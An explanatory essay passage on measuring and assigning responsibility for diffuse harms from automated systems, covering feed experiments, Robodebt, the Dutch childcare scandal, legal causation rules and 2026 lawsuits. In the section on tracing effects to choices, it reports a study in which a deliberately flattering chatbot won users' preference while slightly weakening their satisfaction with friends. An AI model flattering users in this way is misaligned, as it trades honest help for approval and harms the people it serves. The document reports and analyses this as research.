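All these experiments compare people who got one version of a system with people who got another. This method works well if one person's version doesn't affect anyone else, but several of the harms discussed in connection with automated systems involve effects on other people.

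If a platform promoted constructive posts to everybody, politicians and journalists might write more of them, and users who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect these changes to make the benefits larger than those they measured. They also point out that their extension worked only on desktop computers. Their forecast could be wrong, since writers might instead learn to produce whatever the software counted as constructive. But it is a good reason not to treat 0.027 as the largest effect a feed could have, good or bad.

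A comparison of rents could mislead even with perfect records. Suppose a pricing program adds £20 a month to rents in buildings whose landlords use it, and other landlords nearby respond by raising theirs by £12. Comparing the two sets of buildings would show a difference of only £8, although tenants in both are paying more. Comparing whole cities would avoid this problem, but cities also differ in how many homes they build and how many people move there. A comparison can also overstate the program's effect. If the landlords who buy it own the most fashionable buildings, rents there might have risen faster without it.

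In the hiring example, unlike the illness example, a small sample could be enough, but the right data is hard to get. If two of the employers made independent mistakes, about 9 in 100 suitable applicants would be wrongly rejected by both, compared with 30 if the employers shared a model. An auditor could usually detect this difference with a sample of a hundred suitable people, but only by following the same people to both employers. An auditor who visited only one employer would find a 30 per cent rejection rate in either case and could not tell who had been rejected by both.

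Bommasani and colleagues could count such joint failures because their research datasets included every model's decision about each person. An auditor of real employers might send the same invented applications to several firms, but a high rate of joint rejection wouldn't prove that software was the cause. If human recruiters at two firms shared the moderate prejudice described earlier, about 10 in 100 applicants would be rejected by both, and the auditor would need thousands of applications to distinguish that rate from 9 in 100.

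### Whether the effects build up

Small effects build up only if they last, as with the constant bias modelled earlier. Researchers can test for this by checking whether an effect grows while people keep using a system or remains after they stop.

| Study | Length of use | Signs that the effect grows or lasts | Signs that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party were still different the day after | Effects on anger and sadness appeared during use but not afterwards |
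| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Months of use did not cancel the effect | It was no larger than effects found within days in other work |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | People followed new accounts, which changed their later feeds | Hostility between the parties did not change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | People felt better understood by the chatbot as time went on | The shift towards its advice came early and then persisted |

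The effect on hostility seems to level off quickly rather than keep adding up. If a week of altered posts moved people by 2.1 degrees and every further week did the same, the total after six months would be about 55 degrees, more than half the scale. Stray and colleagues found nothing close to that, though the two experiments aren't strictly comparable because theirs used different feeds and measured the gap between the parties.

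The best evidence of accumulation comes from X. People whom Gauthier and colleagues switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the researchers looked at what these people would see with the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher than for people who had never switched.

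So the algorithm had changed something that outlasts any single ranking decision. This would explain why turning it off had so little effect in 2020 and again in 2023. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because nobody in it turned the algorithm on and then off again. The new accounts would have stayed in people's feeds, but we don't know whether people would have kept their new opinions.

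The chatbot evidence is more mixed. In the three-week study, people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood from the beginning, and the feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. The chatbot forgot each conversation, so it can't have been learning how to please them. Other reactions, such as how people felt after a conversation, stayed level or declined slightly. A single conversation also made people expect that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort, and feel that they had already talked the matter through enough. These effects were 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, about the same size as those found after three weeks.

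None of these experiments showed the whole sequence that the invented example assumes, from many harmless outputs to serious harm. The feeds amplified anger, but the anger passed. The shifts in opinion on X may have lasted, but a changed opinion is not an injury. The flattered participants were slightly less satisfied with their friends, but it is unknown whether they would have lost any of them after three years.

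### Tracing an effect to a choice

The experiments are better evidence of what somebody could have done differently. Each changes only one rule or instruction, so researchers can trace any difference in the results to that change, even when no single post or reply caused the difference.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant from the tweets that person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's own selection, and made readers happier. Part of the anger on Twitter resulted from its engineers' choice to predict engagement. However, the third timeline reduced hostility mostly by removing tweets from readers' opponents, while attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. Choosing a better objective would therefore have taken more than asking people what they liked.

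Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and format, and varied only the few lines on how to respond to the user's views. When 500 people tried all three versions and chose which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company might easily pick this version without wanting to hurt anyone. A product manager who released the winner would have evidence that users liked it, but none about its effect on their friendships.

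In the six-month experiment, the altered feeds reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12, but increased use of X by 19. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X. The calm version of the invented feed would lose ten seconds per user per day, so the temptation in that example is at least realistic in size. Across a million people, a loss of 22 seconds each comes to more than 6,000 hours a day, and an executive would see that figure long before anyone had measured the harm.

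## Public inquiries and court cases

Researchers can measure what a feed does to its users, but they rarely learn who approved its design or what that person knew at the time. Public inquiries and courts can often find out, because they can question people under oath and make organisations hand over documents.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that demanded money from people who had claimed welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and went online nationwide in September 2016. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023 after hearing 115 witnesses and receiving more than 958,000 government documents.

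The commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, explains the calculation. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total each employer reported, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared this total with what the person had declared and asked them to explain any difference online. If the person didn't reply, or simply confirmed the total, the software usually divided it evenly among the fortnights it covered. It then recorded an overpayment for any fortnight above the permitted income.

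Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. The software averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 in each. It then calculates an overpayment of A$100 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and she receives a demand for A$1,300 that she doesn't owe. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

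Before Robodebt, staff used averaging only in limited circumstances. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

Robodebt's software applied a fixed rule rather than learning to increase or reduce a quantity, so the case is better evidence about the problem of many hands than about optimised systems. However, the royal commission found that the scheme's managers judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to passages collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Those measures left out harm, and an objective that does so can be dangerous even when only people are pursuing it.

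The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. Some of these deaths may have led officials to review the individual case, but none led to a substantive review of the scheme.

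### The decisions behind the debts

The Robodebt commission found many occasions when somebody could have stopped the scheme. From outside, it had looked like a slow trolley problem, because one rule produced hundreds of thousands of modest demands and no official had to consider most of them. Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy.

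| Date | What people in government knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services were concerned that averaging might conflict with the law | Human Services put the plan to ministers |
| February 2015 | Two ministers received a memo about the need for new legislation | Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legislation |
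| March 2015 | The plan still depended on averaging | Officials left averaging out of the cabinet proposal and wrote that no legislation was needed |
| 2015–16 | Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots had made contact | Human Services launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
| Early 2017 | News reports described many people with wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government |
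| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence | In November, the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone |

The risk was clear from the pilots. The software would average the income of people who didn't respond, so the commission concluded that if 60 per cent didn't respond, about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

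Correct decisions in individual appeals left the scheme's use of income averaging in place for years. Several members of the tribunal that heard the appeals ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services complied with each ruling but went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. When a woman called Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. A second case, brought by a woman called Amato, finally led to a court declaration against the practice.

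This case of many hands was less puzzling than that of the invented ranking company. Some people knew more than others, but partly because officials concealed what they knew. The commission found that the chief lawyer at Human Services had not warned its executives about the legal risk because she knew they didn't want such advice. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission rejected as "untrue" Morrison's evidence that he had been told income averaging was established practice.

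### Who faced consequences

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the causes of many-hands problems discussed earlier. It recommended that anyone proposing a new policy to cabinet have to attach legal advice on whether the policy needs legislation, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. The commission wanted the government to be able to make disciplinary declarations against former agency heads, so that they could not escape discipline by leaving.

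The commission also referred people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. According to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission received six names and at first declined to investigate, partly because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. By then, a separate public service inquiry had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven more cases were still open.

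The anti-corruption body later did investigate, and in March 2026 it published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. ACOSS (2026), the national body for community services, reported that the other four, including Morrison and the former departmental secretary Kathryn Campbell, were found not to have engaged in corrupt conduct. They may still have acted wrongly, because a person can be careless or wilfully ignorant without being corrupt.

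The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions were inadmissible. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption inquiry can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors can't then use the answers against them. Such an inquiry is therefore better at establishing who did what than at getting anyone punished.

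### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit to parents who use childcare. Between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and some parents had to return all the benefit they had ever received because of a tiny mistake. DutchNews (2023) gives the example of parents who had failed to submit supporting documents on time.

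The harm came from harsh rules combined with selective checking. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) summarises the second of two parliamentary inquiries. The committee found that the law made parents responsible for complicated information that was easy to get wrong, and that officials treated mistakes as fraud. Faults in how agencies selected people for checks made some groups more likely to be suspected. Agencies then worsened the harm by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores.

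As an invented example, suppose that 10 per cent of families in each of two groups make a small mistake, and that officials check 30 per cent of the first group but only 10 per cent of the second. If each group has a thousand families, officials will catch 30 in the first and 10 in the second. An official who saw only those totals might conclude that the first group cheats three times as often. If each family had to repay only the amount of its mistake, the unequal checking would still be unfair but would cost most families very little, whereas full repayment would ruin them financially.

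The committee singled out both the cabinet's decisions when it introduced the General Income-Dependent Schemes Act, the law behind the benefits, and parliament's failure to repair errors that had lasted almost two decades. It also criticised the way the government paid for enforcement. Officials justified spending on fraud checks by the money they expected to recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. As with Robodebt, officials could easily measure the money recovered but not the harm to families.

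The committee blamed institutions much more than individuals. It concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed, that agencies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had not protected people, although administrative judges knew of the devastating results. MPs and journalists had also pushed for tougher policies. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the first inquiry also faulted ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges.

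The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister a year later. A collective resignation may be a fitting response to collective fault, but it doesn't identify which ministers made the worst decisions. The 2024 committee wanted to let courts test laws against the constitution, increase the data protection authority's budget and eventually abolish the benefits system. It warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and could cause another one.

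### Proving who was harmed

A person with a Robodebt notice could prove that the scheme had demanded money from them, but the ranking company's patients have no document showing that the company made them ill. In most civil cases, claimants must prove that there is a more than 50 per cent chance that the defendant caused their injury. With no other information, the chance for each patient is only 3.5 per cent (365 ÷ 10,365). Every patient would therefore lose, even if everyone in court agreed that the company had made 365 people ill.

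This rule also produces an abrupt jump in what a company has to pay. If the feed caused 9,999 extra illnesses a year against a background of 10,000, the chance that it caused any one patient's illness would be just under 50 per cent, and the company would pay nothing. If it caused 10,001, every patient could win, and the company would have to compensate 20,001 people although it had harmed only about half of them.

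The calculation depends on which patients a court groups together. The table assumes that each inference adds the same risk whatever the user's background risk.

| Patient | Background risk per year | Risk added by the feed | Chance that the feed caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 1% | 0.0365% | 3.5% |
| User who reads ten times as much | 1% | 0.365% | 27% |
| Typical user with an unusually low background risk | 0.01% | 0.0365% | 78% |

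A patient from a group that rarely gets the disease could win her case, even though the feed had added no more to her risk than to anyone else's. To win, someone with the usual background risk would need to have seen more than 100,000 posts in a year, or about 274 a day.

The figure of 3.5 per cent is also correct only if the feed protected nobody. In the earlier example where the feed made 565 people ill and protected 200 others, the chance that it caused any given patient's illness would be 5.5 per cent. The excess therefore gives only a minimum for that chance.

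### Other rules of causation

Courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation when it would defeat the claims of people who have clearly been wronged. One approach is to ask whether the defendant made a material contribution to the harm, meaning one too large to ignore. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had breathed silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. Britain's House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had materially contributed to his lung disease.

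Whether this helps the feed's victims depends on which version described earlier is true. If every post does a little damage, the feed contributed to every patient's illness, much as the dust did, though a court would still have to decide whether the contribution was more than trivial. If only rare posts trigger the illness, the feed contributed nothing to the 10,000 background cases, and a patient would still have to show that theirs was not one of them.

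British courts have gone further for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Several employers may have exposed the same worker, and doctors can't tell whose asbestos was responsible. Since *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), a worker has been able to win by showing that an employer's fault materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), exposure at work had raised a woman's risk only 18 per cent above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The chance that it had caused her cancer was therefore about 15 per cent (18 out of 118), but the court held the employer liable in full. If courts treated the feed the same way, all 10,365 patients could win. Judges have confined this exception to a narrow range of diseases, so it probably wouldn't apply to the ranking company.

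American courts took a different approach to the drug DES, which doctors gave to pregnant women and which increased the risk of cancer in their daughters. Many companies had made it, and years later the daughters often couldn't find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would be liable in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

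Market-share liability addresses cases where patients can't identify which company made them ill. If ten feeds each carried a tenth of the inferences and the illness had no other cause, each company could pay a tenth of the damages. But this doesn't help patients who can't show that any feed made them ill. The only company in the original example has a market share of 100 per cent, but the chance that it caused a particular illness is 3.5 per cent.

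Proportional liability accounts for that uncertainty by making the defendant pay each person's loss multiplied by the chance that the defendant caused it. The House of Lords used a version of this in *Barker v Corus* (2006), dividing liability among employers according to how much each had added to the risk of mesothelioma. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months, because many employers had closed and victims would have gone without part of their compensation.

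If each illness costs £50,000, the company's total bill varies enormously with the rule.

| Rule | Payment to each patient | Total paid for one year |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional liability | About £1,760 | £18.25 million |
| Full liability for increasing the risk | £50,000 | About £518 million |

Only proportional liability makes the company pay for the harm it did and no more. But like the compensation fund described earlier, it sends most of the money to people the feed never harmed. It is also expensive, because a court or an insurer has to deal with 10,365 small claims. A government could avoid both problems by suing for a penalty based on the total, but the patients would receive nothing unless the government passed the money on.

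In a defective design claim, the claimant argues that the company should have built the product differently, often by pointing to a safer alternative that was practical and affordable. The argument for a defect would be strong here, because the ranking company could have shown calm posts and lost only one second of attention per inference. The patients would not have to identify the particular post that did the damage. They would still have to prove that the design as a whole had caused their own illnesses, and the chance that it did is still 3.5 per cent.

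### The 2026 trials over social media

Claims about design reached American juries in 2026. In a Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March, after a five-week trial, the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube negligent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Business Standard's *Meta challenges US jury verdict in teen social media addiction case* reports that TikTok and Snap, also defendants, each settled for an undisclosed sum before the trial.

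Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which never stops adding posts. In *Automated Trouble*, Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) had already surveyed cases from 2018 and 2019 and concluded that harm on social media comes from algorithms in combination with platform design, commercial interests and the way people use the service.

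Design is hard to separate from content. Infinite scroll would hold few people's attention if every post were dull. The companies repeatedly objected that the woman's case was straying into content. The invented ranking system would be harder to sue over than infinite scroll, because the harm comes from its choice of which posts to show. American courts have disagreed about whether recommending a post is the platform's own conduct or part of publishing what someone else wrote.

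The jury found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the woman's harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, such a factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. This suited her claim that social media had worsened her difficulties, not that it had created all of them. It also allowed the jury to hold two companies liable for the same injury. Meta has responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be linked to a single app.

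The two sides were arguing about one person's life, and no agreed figure exists for that, unlike the 3.5 per cent in the invented example. Experiments on feeds have found no clear effect on the average adult's well-being over a few months, but they didn't test what years of use do to a child who becomes addicted. A jury's conclusion about one woman also doesn't measure the platforms' effect on most of their users. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and each claimant would have a different history.

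Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, but it may still be overturned on appeal. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The state brought the case, so the penalty did not depend on tracing a particular child's illness to a particular feature. Meta said it would appeal. Neither jury had to decide whether a company is a group agent that can deserve blame, since the law already treats companies as bodies that can be sued.

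### Chatbots and rents

In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the product was defective. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. OpenAI denies liability.

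In lawsuits over chatbots, families can produce the conversations, so a jury can read an alarming reply. A patient harmed by a feed usually has no comparable record to show. But the conversations may have gone on for months, and the parents may argue that the whole relationship did more damage than any one message. The company can answer that the young person was already unwell, and a settlement leaves that dispute undecided.

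The US government can enforce competition law without identifying individual causes of harm. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential information from competing landlords to keep rents high. To prove a breach, the government did not need to identify a rent that was too high or a tenant who had overpaid, because it objected to the way the landlords shared information. Tenants who want damages still have to show that they paid more as a result.

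In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. It would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering their prices, and accept a monitor. These terms restrict the rule used to calculate rents, but leave each individual rent to the software and the landlord.

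### Two European laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for cumulative harm before anyone sues them. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design and use of their services, including their algorithms. Those risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, such as changing how they rank posts, and must pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

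A company under these duties would have to ask about the 365 illnesses even if nobody had found a victim or a harmful post, so an executive could not easily defend herself by saying that the question had never occurred to her. But the company carries out its own assessment, and even an honest one could miss the harm, as the year-long trial described earlier would more often than not. The invented company has only a million users, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. If four large companies' feeds together caused an illness, each company might truthfully report that changing its own feed would not prevent it.

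The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm has occurred. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The injuries covered include medically recognised psychological harm.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the analyst's finding about heavy users. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume that a defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that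 a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It might use its own figures to argue that 96.5 per cent of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. National courts will have to decide whether a statistic about the whole group is enough to defeat one patient's claim. If it is, the presumption of causation will be of little use to people whose illness already has a high background rate.

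The law may also be difficult to apply to systems that keep changing. If a company released its feed before the December date, the old rules apply until it substantially modifies the feed, which then counts as a new product. The ranking company makes 1,040 small changes a year. A lawyer could argue that none of them was substantial, even if almost nothing of the original system remained by the end of the year.
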